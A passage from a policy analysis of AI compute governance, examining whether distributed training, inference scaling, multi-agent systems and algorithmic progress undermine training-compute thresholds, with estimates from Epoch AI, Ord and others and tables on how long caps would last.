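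The hardest case is a developer who wants to stay hidden. Rules about clusters were written for concentrated training. For example, Ansari notes that the revoked US executive order defined a reportable cluster partly by a network speed above 100 gigabits per second. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a simulation study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that proposed limits on cluster size are insufficient by themselves, though the developer's cost of evading them rises steeply with scale. However, the simulation extrapolates far beyond the sizes anyone has tested.

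Spreading a training run over many small sites may make the chips harder to track, but the developer still needs them. Low-communication training reduces the data that sites exchange, while the number of operations stays the same or rises. With eight sites, Charles and colleagues' 2.4-billion-parameter model would have needed about 25% more compute to match ordinary training. Covenant-72B's chips were idle 5.5% of the time. If both losses applied to the same run, the developer would need about a third more chip time than in a single cluster. That increase is moderate, and it would probably be larger with dozens of sites.

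Controls that work by making chips scarce therefore remain mostly effective. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant and the largest companies to stay ahead, because those companies can adopt any useful new method and run it on far more chips. The legal thresholds also still apply.

Because chips are scarce, a high compute limit is much harder to evade than a low one. To exceed 10^26 FLOP, a scattered project would need more than 200 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, and Barnett points out that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. But he also warns that a small untracked share can be enough chips for a large run. Training Covenant-72B took perhaps 160 chips at a time and used almost half of the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow, so enforcing a cap that low would depend almost entirely on knowing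 where the chips are.

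## Whether composed systems and longer running time replace training compute

Spreading a training run over many small sites does not reduce the compute it needs. A developer could reduce training compute by training a smaller model and using more computation each time the model runs, known as inference compute. The developer could let the model work longer on each task or combine several models and tools in a composed system. On many tasks, longer running time can make up for roughly a tenfold cut in training compute, and for a larger cut when a computer can check the answers. The case for composed systems is weaker, because much of their advantage seems to come from running a strong model more often.

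### Why running a model longer helps

The simplest method is to let the model try again. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and is almost certain to succeed in 1,000. But the extra attempts are only useful if someone can recognise the right answer. A programmer can run automatic tests on a thousand candidate programs, but nobody can easily check a thousand business plans. Repetition also doesn't help with problems the model never solves.

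Other methods make each attempt longer. A model can reason step by step before it answers, or a search program can use it to explore many possible moves ahead, as game-playing systems do. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how much training compute such methods could replace:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute saved |
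|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks with several reasoning steps or easier subtasks | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They had seen the largest savings only in programming problems and formal mathematical proofs. They excluded tasks that depend on particular facts or on narrow skills such as rhyming, because running a model longer can't supply a fact it never learned.

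Villalobos and Atkinson also drew on evidence from outside language. They trained agents of different sizes to play the board game Hex and varied how far each one searched ahead. For weaker agents, about 40 times more search made up for a tenfold cut in training compute. This tradeoff disappeared as agents approached perfect play, which required both a large model and a long search. They also warned that the savings from different methods don't multiply, and expected combining them to save at most a factor of 100 to 1,000.

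In 2023 this was mainly a forecast. The prediction was that a model like GPT-4 could, on some tasks, match one trained with 100 times as much compute, but that companies would not offer this to everyone because of the running costs. Companies would keep the strongest versions for themselves, perhaps to speed up their own AI research, or offer them to a few customers.

### Ord's argument that thresholds could break

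OpenAI made long running times part of a standard product in late 2024 with o1, the first widely known reasoning model. It used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers how it would affect regulation if companies put most of their additional compute into running models this way.

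Ord suggests a rule of thumb for comparing models, in which each tenfold increase counts as one order of magnitude:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Under this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), which Ord rounds up to 10^27. A model trained with a tenth of the European threshold would then perform like a model well above the American thresholds. The 0.7 is a rough midpoint of earlier estimates, and applying it across four orders of magnitude assumes that the gains continue well beyond the range Villalobos and Atkinson expected for most tasks.

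Ord accepts that existing methods often stop helping at some point, but thinks companies are quickly pushing that point back. He cites OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the small model o1-mini on a set of visual puzzles, with results improving over that range. But part of that improvement comes from o3 being a better model than o1-mini. The example therefore shows that a strong model can make use of a lot of compute, but not that a weak model could.

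Heavy inference would also reduce some risks. If a new model needs 100 times as much compute per task, its developer can run only 1% as many copies on the chips that trained it. Stolen or openly released weights would be less useful because the thief or user would have to pay for the computation. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them. These effects would help a regulator worried about AI doing huge amounts of work, but they offer little protection against someone who wants one very good answer to a dangerous question.

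### What the measurements show

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checks Ord's argument against public benchmark results and concludes that thresholds remain useful. Ruiloba Portilla did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff drafted Scher and colleagues' treaty, and Barnett was his mentor. His conclusion therefore suits the people who supported the work, though he reports findings for and against it.

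In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores rose with the number of tokens a model used and then levelled off, for models from every half-year. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but his token counts differ by a factor of 14.

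The exchange favours small models even more when measured in operations, because a smaller model uses fewer of them per token. If both models had split their training compute optimally between size and data, the smaller would have a little under a third of the larger one's parameters. Generating 14 times as many tokens would then take it only four to five times as much compute. Actual models depart from that split, so this correction is rough, but counting only tokens overstates the compute needed to replace training.

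These results come from comparing models that companies happened to release. Models with more training compute may also be newer and have better data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, released on the same day, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger model used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench the smaller model gained more, possibly because the tasks were easy enough for it. On this evidence, extra running time helps a small model least on hard problems, the kind that most worries regulators.

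Policymakers who set a cap can't assume this pattern will last. Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and, on most benchmarks, could use more tokens before their scores levelled off. Within the measured range, the figures support a gain equivalent to about ten times the training compute on some tasks. Ord's gain of nearly a thousandfold has not been shown for general work.

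### Longer running time inside training

Running time can also feed back into training. Ord describes how the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero improved itself:

1. A model suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search program calls the model thousands of times per move, which makes the combination much stronger than the model alone.
3. The combination plays 25,000 games against itself.
4. Developers train the model to predict the moves the combination chose, so that it plays better without the search.
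5. They repeat the process with the improved model.

In Go, the rules determine who won, so the system always gets reliable feedback. Mathematics and programming are similar, because software can check a proof or test a program. Other subjects have no such check, and a model that learns from its own unchecked answers may learn its mistakes.

If language models could improve this way repeatedly, a developer might train a series of better models of the same size. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for this exist but finds no direct evidence that companies are doing it. Developers are making models smaller relative to their training compute, so generating practice material takes less computation. The cost of reaching a given score on one broad index fell by a median factor of 73 per year, although his other ways of averaging gave factors from 27 to 32,000. The rules could still cover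 the computation used for these methods. Erben and colleagues would count it when a developer builds the methods into the training pipeline, but would exclude computation that customers use later.

### GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best-known case of a better model from a smaller training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that its final training run probably took less compute than GPT-4.5's. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern.

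Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much on pre-training as on everything after it. Epoch AI estimates that the post-training methods behind reasoning models then let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a company that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match the result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a larger model, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time and the experimental compute because competitors were ahead in programming.

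The exact ratio between the two models is unknown. Epoch AI's list of large models includes a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5's training compute. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which at 35% utilisation would be between 1 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders therefore can't be sure that even GPT-4.5 was below the American thresholds.

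GPT-5 does not show that running time alone replaces training, because OpenAI also changed how it trained the model, which helped the model make better use of longer running time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the company did not need less computing overall. A government monitoring the company's chips would have seen this growth, even though the compute used for final training runs fell.

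Epoch AI also expected the decline to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute in eight months, and any further growth would noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

Reasoning models had already made training compute harder to estimate from outside. For many models whose developers publish little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. It doesn't use this method for reasoning models, because longer running time changes the relationship between training compute and scores. Erben and colleagues had suggested that regulators use a similar calculation to spot undeclared or understated training runs, but it would now work poorly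 for many leading models. Epoch AI also thinks that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, three small reasoning models from OpenAI, were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so capable models of this kind can fall below the European threshold.

### Whether several models can do what none could do alone

A composed system usually uses more computation than any of its members. If five models beat one, it may be because they complement each other, as the patchwork hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues would suggest, or only because the group had five attempts. To separate these explanations, researchers have to give the best member as much computation as the whole group and compare the results.

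*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang et al., 2024) describes a system in which six openly available models each answered a question, then read all six answers and wrote improved versions. Finally, one model combined the results. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another AI model judges which of two responses is better, the group scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o and 51.3% for the group's best member alone. At first, this looks like strong evidence that the models complement each other.

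This is close to the case that worries critics of compute thresholds. Epoch AI puts Llama 3 70B, one of the six models, just under 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25, so a group that included models below the European threshold beat a model above it. But AlpacaEval measures which response a judge prefers, and combining several drafts is a good way to write a more complete one. The result is much weaker evidence of whether the group could solve a problem too hard for every member.

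*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), by Wenzhe Li and colleagues, made the missing comparison between a mixture of different models and the best single model, which answered several times and combined its own answers. The single model beat the mixture by 6.6 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, and by an average of 3.8 points on tests that included academic knowledge, mathematics and reasoning about code. Adding weaker models made the answers more varied but lowered their average quality, and quality mattered more. So a single model could get most of the benefit credited to mixing by running longer. A threshold on training compute misses that gain, and adding up the training compute of every model in a mixture would not catch it either.

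Mixing should help more when each member has knowledge the others lack, or when a job divides naturally into parts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* with agents, which are models that use tools and take several steps towards a goal. They compared single agents with groups organised in four different ways, across 180 configurations, keeping the tools and token budgets the same.

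The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can research different questions in parallel, a group with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent. In a planning task where each step depends on the last, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse, because the agents used up their budget talking to one another. Groups also stopped helping much once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time. When agents worked independently and nobody checked their results, errors multiplied 17-fold, compared with about fourfold under a coordinator.

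The budgets were equal, so the financial result shows that organising agents into groups can add something beyond computation. It does not establish the strong claim about modular AI, because the single agents could already do part of the work and the groups contained capable general-purpose models. A test of the strong claim would use a group of models trained below a compute threshold. Their task would be one that a single larger model could do, but that no model in the group could do alone, even with unlimited attempts.

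Two results from 2026 come from systems built around far more capable models. In May, Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of cooperating agents, scored 48% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. That score should be compared with the score of the underlying model alone, and any gain combines the benefits of dividing the work, checking it and spending more time on it. Villalobos and Atkinson expected longer running time to help most in mathematics with checkable answers. The result is therefore better evidence that a strong model has unused ability than that weak models can replace a strong one.

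In September, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and the test, which the foundation uses to compare different companies' models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

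The same model went from failing more than a third of the test to failing almost none of it, with no change in its training compute. No weaker model supplied a missing skill, so this too is a case of drawing more capability from a strong model. The result matters more for evaluations than for compute thresholds. A regulator who tests a model with one harness may badly underestimate what a developer, or a customer with better software, can get out of it.

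### How many chips heavy inference needs

Ord's example illustrates how much compute extra running time uses. Under the corrected scaling law, the best model that 10^24 FLOP can train has about 95 billion parameters and needs about 1.9 × 10^11 FLOP to process a token. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, 10,000 attempts at it use about 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 1/500,000 of the compute that trained the model.

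| Use | H100s needed at 35% utilisation |
|---|---|
| One such answer | 1 for 1.5 hours, or 16 for 6 minutes |
| 250 answers a day | 16 |
| 1 million answers a day | about 64,000 |

The assumed utilisation is optimistic for generating text, and a model this size wouldn't fit in the memory of a single H100, but the contrast would hold even if either assumption were far off. Barnett's point that heavy inference may need large, monitored clusters applies to a company that wants AI to do the work of thousands of researchers, but a person who needs a few excellent answers could stay under the 16-H100 monitoring threshold in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty.

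For now, chips limit the total amount of such work. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned that a shortage of computing was probably near if trends continued, especially for agents that handle long tasks. But according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of hardware could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. At that rate, a cap on the number of chips would have to shrink by about that factor each year to keep the amount of work constant.

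### Regulating how people run models

Since a total that included inference would depend on how people use a model, Ord instead suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models that developers have trained to benefit from long running times. This would cover most reasoning models of any size, though he admits it would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Ruiloba Portilla would keep the thresholds but allow for the jump in ability that inference can bring. If a cap allowed for a tenfold jump, it would have to be set at 10^24 FLOP to protect against dangers that would otherwise begin at 10^25. Allowing for a thousandfold jump, close to Ord's example, would lower the cap to 10^22, where Scher and colleagues would only begin to monitor training.

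Regulators could also supervise the companies that run models for customers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assesses 20 ways to do this and sorts them by purpose. Six monitor what a system is doing, seven verify that the monitoring records are true, and seven let somebody intervene. He rated how ready each one is, mainly from the documentation of four large providers:

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
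|---|---|---|
| Commercial basis in use today | 15 | Counting tokens per request, verifying accounts, limiting request rates, filtering outputs, suspending a deployment |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof from secure hardware of which model ran |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Cryptographic proof that a given model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

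The large first group is less encouraging than it looks, because providers built most of these tools for billing, security and customer service, and Ansari's top rating means only that the underlying technology is in commercial use. A second rater scored seven of the 20, gave five the same rating as Ansari, and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

The tools work best when the provider is honest and the user has limited skill. A provider that counts tokens can notice an account making 10,000 attempts at the same problem, but a determined user could spread the requests over many accounts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model elsewhere, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards trained into it. None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Ansari's ratings also leave out models that people run on their own hardware, where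 a small model with a long running time would be hardest to find.

Supervising how people use models also intrudes more on privacy than counting training compute. A regulator learns little about ordinary people from the size of a training run, but records of individual requests can reveal medical problems, business plans or political views. Limiting the records to token counts would protect people better, though a regulator would then struggle to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one that uses a similar number of tokens.

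In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts examine whole companies. They warn that judging one component in isolation can lead to the wrong conclusion about the whole system, and they want auditors to see internal models, computing records and the software around a model. With that access, auditors could test a composed system as its developer uses it, including versions too expensive to sell. They define frontier AI by performance within a year of the best systems, so the definition could cover a company that assembled a strong system from small models. But auditors can measure that performance only once the system exists, too late for a cap meant to stop anyone from building it.

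## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models that lawmakers had in mind. Published estimates of how fast the required compute falls range from 1.6 to 60 times a year, largely because researchers have measured different things. For abilities new to the frontier, a fall of 3 to 10 times a year fits the evidence best. At that rate, a rule with a tenfold safety margin would last one to two years. The compute needed for an ability that some model already has usually falls faster.

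### Pushing the frontier and catching up with it

Researchers call this fall algorithmic progress, although better training data contributes to it as well as better algorithms. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes R₀ FLOP today will take, after t years,

R(t) = R₀ / g^t

But no single value of g fits every case. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) distinguishes catch-up from progress at the frontier. The rate of catch-up is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. Progress at the frontier is how much improved methods raise the capability of the best models for a given amount of compute. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the first author of the draft treaty that would cap training at 10^24 FLOP.

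Catch-up is fairly easy to measure from release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because it requires a comparison with models nobody has trained, such as one built with 2012 methods and a huge amount of compute. Researchers usually estimate how such models would perform by training old designs at several small sizes and extrapolating.

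Catching up tends to be faster because later developers can learn from the model ahead of them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model distilled from Google's BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. But as Epoch AI points out, distillation doesn't let developers reach a level of capability that no existing model has.

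### How researchers estimate the rate

The usual historical estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted scaling laws, with extra terms for improvement over time, to more than 200 test results on two standard collections of text from language models of 2012 to 2023. The paper estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. An earlier study, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found a similar pace in image recognition, where the compute needed halved every 9 months.

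The 2024 estimate is less precise than that interval suggests. Epoch AI reports that the interval widened to between 1.5 and 64 times a year with updated data. The fitted model also falsely assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

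Predicting text is also not what regulators worry about. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to give each model a single capability score, C. They then related it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

The term k measures how much capability rises with more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k required models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way. It averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each generation. Among the most capable non-distilled models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

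That result depends heavily on a dozen Llama models. The first generation implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5 a year, the second by a factor of 4, and the third by a factor of 20. The researchers couldn't identify why the third estimate is so much higher. Based on the confidence intervals for all three generations, they give a range of 1 to 50 for the yearly factor.

Scher estimated the fall directly from models instead of using the formula. He sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks and found those that reached each level with less training compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line through these models. For the median level, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 per year. An average weighted by his own judgement of the data gave a factor of 57, which he rounds to 60.

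At individual capability levels, the compute needed fell by between 2 times and almost 30,000 times a year. The highest rate came from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first and that an Anthropic model, which had apparently needed far less compute, matched about a week later. No one had made a discovery that large in that week. Excluding Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another heavily trained model, lowered the weighted average to 44 times a year but left the median at 16, so the median is the safer figure. Scher's best guess for the coming year was 20 times, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

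He also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family. The newer one came out seven and a half months after the older and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed falls about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering, so it costs more to run than the older, larger one. Part of the apparent saving in training compute is therefore a shift to inference. The shift doesn't explain all of the saving, because the two models were also close in ability before their developers trained them to follow instructions or reason.

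Critics of the 60-fold estimate also pointed out that newer developers may train specifically for the benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time. One critic who called the method unreliable still expected fast catch-up, predicting that the least compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year. Scher predicted a 20-fold fall.

Epoch AI's best guess in 2026 was that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The researcher who made that guess also worked on both studies by Ho and colleagues, and calls the evidence shoddy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study.

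### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the gap between 3 and 10 times a year comes from post-training. The methods behind reasoning models cut the pre-training compute needed roughly tenfold. Spread over two years, that is about 3.2 times a year, and multiplying it by the older rate of 3 gives almost 10. Regulators shouldn't assume that developers will find another saving of that size every two years.

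Distillation accounts for much of the gap between 10 and 60. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models because their training compute doesn't include the compute used for the teacher. Scher included them because developers who are catching up will use whatever teachers they can get. Each choice suits the question being studied, but outsiders often can't tell which models a developer trained by distillation.

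After allowing for cheaper hardware, the price of getting a given score from openly released models falls about threefold a year, close to the historical rate of efficiency gains in pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this match is a coincidence. The price reflects the cost of running a model, and the essay attributes most of the fall in that cost to distillation, not to more efficient training. If that is right, the price trend is not independent evidence for the pre-training rate.

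Differences between developers add a lot of noise to estimates of this rate. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that techniques particular to one developer changed the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. Improvements shared across the industry reduced it by a factor of only 7.5 over the period studied. If an inefficient developer reaches a capability first and an efficient one follows, the drop in compute looks like fast progress even if neither has improved its techniques in between.

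A more basic disagreement is about where the gains come from. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that better data had contributed more than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models with every combination of seven model designs and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the oldest design to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7.

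The two savings overlap. Multiplied together, they would come to 44 times, but the newest design with the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest design with the oldest data, or 1.57 times a year. Patel and Han suggest this is below the usual estimate because their models were tiny, their tests were easy, and they left out synthetic data and data bought from experts. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text.

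The historical rate implies that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. When they added published estimates for the improvements they hadn't tested, the total was still less than a 100-fold gain.

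Their explanation is that some improvements are worth more at larger scale. Suppose the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−p) with an old method and C^(−q) with a new one, where C is training compute and q is larger than p. To match a new model trained with C, the old method needs more compute by a factor that grows in proportion to

C^(q/p − 1)

If q were one and a half times p, for example, every hundredfold increase in compute would make the new method's advantage ten times larger. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design most language models used before the transformer, also grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

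For a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, extrapolation suggests that the switch to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Better division of compute between model size and data cut it by another factor of 3.7, and all other improvements by a factor of about 2.6. Together these make a factor of roughly 3,360, or 2.1 per year. For a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, ten years of algorithmic progress might have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, less than the gain from better chips.

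These figures depend on a long extrapolation. Most of the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the models the figures are supposed to describe. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. But the qualitative finding matters for policy because it means some of the measured progress came from companies buying more chips and getting more out of methods they already had.

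### How long a compute cap lasts

The formula for R(t) also gives how long a threshold lasts. If a regulator sets the threshold a factor of m below the compute at which danger begins, the margin is gone after ln m / ln g years. The third column of the table gives this time for a tenfold margin.

The last column shows how long it would be before 16 H100s could train, in a year, a model with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. Sixteen H100s is the largest cluster that the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored. At 35% utilisation, such a cluster performs about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so the compute needed would have to fall about 570-fold.

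| Fall per year | Source | Tenfold margin lasts | 10^26 FLOP falls within reach of 16 H100s after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | Patel and Han | 61 months | 14 years |
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 37 months | 8.6 years |
| 3 times | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 25 months | 5.8 years |
| 6 times | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 15 months | 3.5 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 12 months | 2.8 years |
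| 16 times | Scher, median | 10 months | 2.3 years |
| 60 times | Scher, weighted average | 7 months | 1.6 years |

The fastest rates probably overstate how quickly a working cap would erode. Catching up requires a stronger model to learn from, and a cap would prevent anyone from training one. Developers could still use the models that existed when the cap began as teachers, so they would soon reach today's level with permitted amounts of compute. Going beyond that level would take progress at the frontier, which is slower. The rows from 3 to 10 therefore seem the most relevant to a cap, and even they come from a period when developers could freely buy more compute.

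The evidence conflicts on whether a cap would also slow research. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, because developers couldn't exploit methods that improve with scale and might never notice them in small experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) doubts that caps alone would have a dramatic effect. He catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Half of them would have been possible even under a cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or a cap of eight H100s.

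A few innovations may account for most of the gains, so the number of innovations is a poor measure of their value. But the transformer is by far the most valuable innovation in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, and their experiments showed its advantage with less than a millionth of the compute that even the strictest proposed cap allows. A cap wouldn't stop developers from finding something like the transformer, though it would stop them from getting larger gains by scaling up known methods.

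Such a discovery would be a serious problem for a cap because much of the gain could arrive at once. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. A cap with a tenfold margin might hold for years and then fail within months of a single publication. The lifetimes in the table are averages over periods with few such jumps, so a government that relied on them would have little warning.

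### How a filter ages

A threshold that only selects models for testing becomes outdated in two ways. Capabilities that once needed a large training run become achievable below it, and growing budgets put more and more models above it.

The European threshold illustrates the first effect. In the year after developers' duties began, the compute needed for a capability that initially took 10^25 FLOP would have fallen to about 3.3 × 10^24 at the historical rate, 1.7 × 10^24 at six times a year, or 6 × 10^23 at Scher's median. The faster rates apply here because a filter lets developers train large teachers, and the Commission doesn't count a teacher's compute towards the student's total. A filter is still useful for finding new dangers, but within a year or two after a dangerous ability first appears, smaller developers may be able to reproduce it without telling anyone.

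*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Kumar and Manning, forecasts the second effect. It assumes that the total compute used for AI will grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year and that developers will keep dividing training compute between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023.

| Models counted | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
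| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Steady growth between those dates would put about 60 models above 10^25 and 9 above 10^26 in October 2026, figures that regulators can compare with their own registers. Kumar and Manning expect the yearly additions to increase, so somewhat lower counts would still fit their forecast. Their assumption about growth in total AI compute still looks reasonable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, though total AI compute may grow at a different rate. GPT-5's final training run was smaller, which shows that developers may put their extra compute elsewhere.

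The forecast differs from the number of models that European or American officials would have to supervise. It includes Chinese models that may never reach those markets, and image or video generators that the AI Act may not treat as general-purpose. It leaves out companies that modify somebody else's model. Because the database lists only notable models, the medians may be too low, especially for models far below the frontier.

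### What each remedy costs

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to limit the number of regulated models. Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP. On the median forecast, this would roughly halve the number of models covered by the end of 2028. But regulators would lose information about models between the old and new thresholds just as those models became more capable, and they would face the same workload again in a few years.

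A threshold tied to the frontier would keep the workload steady. A law covering every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far would capture 14 to 16 models a year until 2028, according to the median forecast, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The 165 models above the fixed threshold are a running total, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Over four years, the moving threshold would cover about 60 models.

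It would also let known dangers escape sooner, because the threshold would rise while the compute they require fell. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a capability at the frontier today drops below the threshold after ln 10 / ln(5g) years:

| Fall in required compute per year | Fixed threshold | Threshold tied to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 10 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 8 months |
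| 16 times | 10 months | 6 months |

Like Hooker's percentile, a moving threshold would leave developers unsure in advance whether the law would apply to them. A rival's larger model could exempt a planned run before training finished, and rivals might keep the size of their runs secret. A moving threshold therefore suits a regulator with a small staff whose only job is to examine the newest models, but it would be a poor way to control abilities already known to be dangerous.

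Scheduled reviews avoid the need to predict g. Every year, officials could test a sample of models from just below the threshold and adjust the threshold based on the results. Ansari points out that the AI Act allows the Commission to update its threshold but doesn't prescribe a formula. An automatic formula would be quicker and harder to lobby against, but credible estimates range from 2 to 50 times a year, so nobody knows which rate to use. Reviews take staff time and leave developers unsure of their future duties. Even with annual reviews, if the compute needed fell sixfold a year, the threshold would be too high by a factor of six just before each review.

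A regulator has to keep lowering a compute cap because it can't wait for a dangerous model to appear below it. If governments lowered the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty just fast enough to match algorithmic progress, it would reach 10^22 in a little over four years if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and in about two and a half years if it falls sixfold. The treaty now monitors training from 10^22 FLOP but doesn't ban it at that level. A run of that size costs about $7,000 at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, so the ban would then apply to work that university groups and many individuals can afford, most of it harmless.

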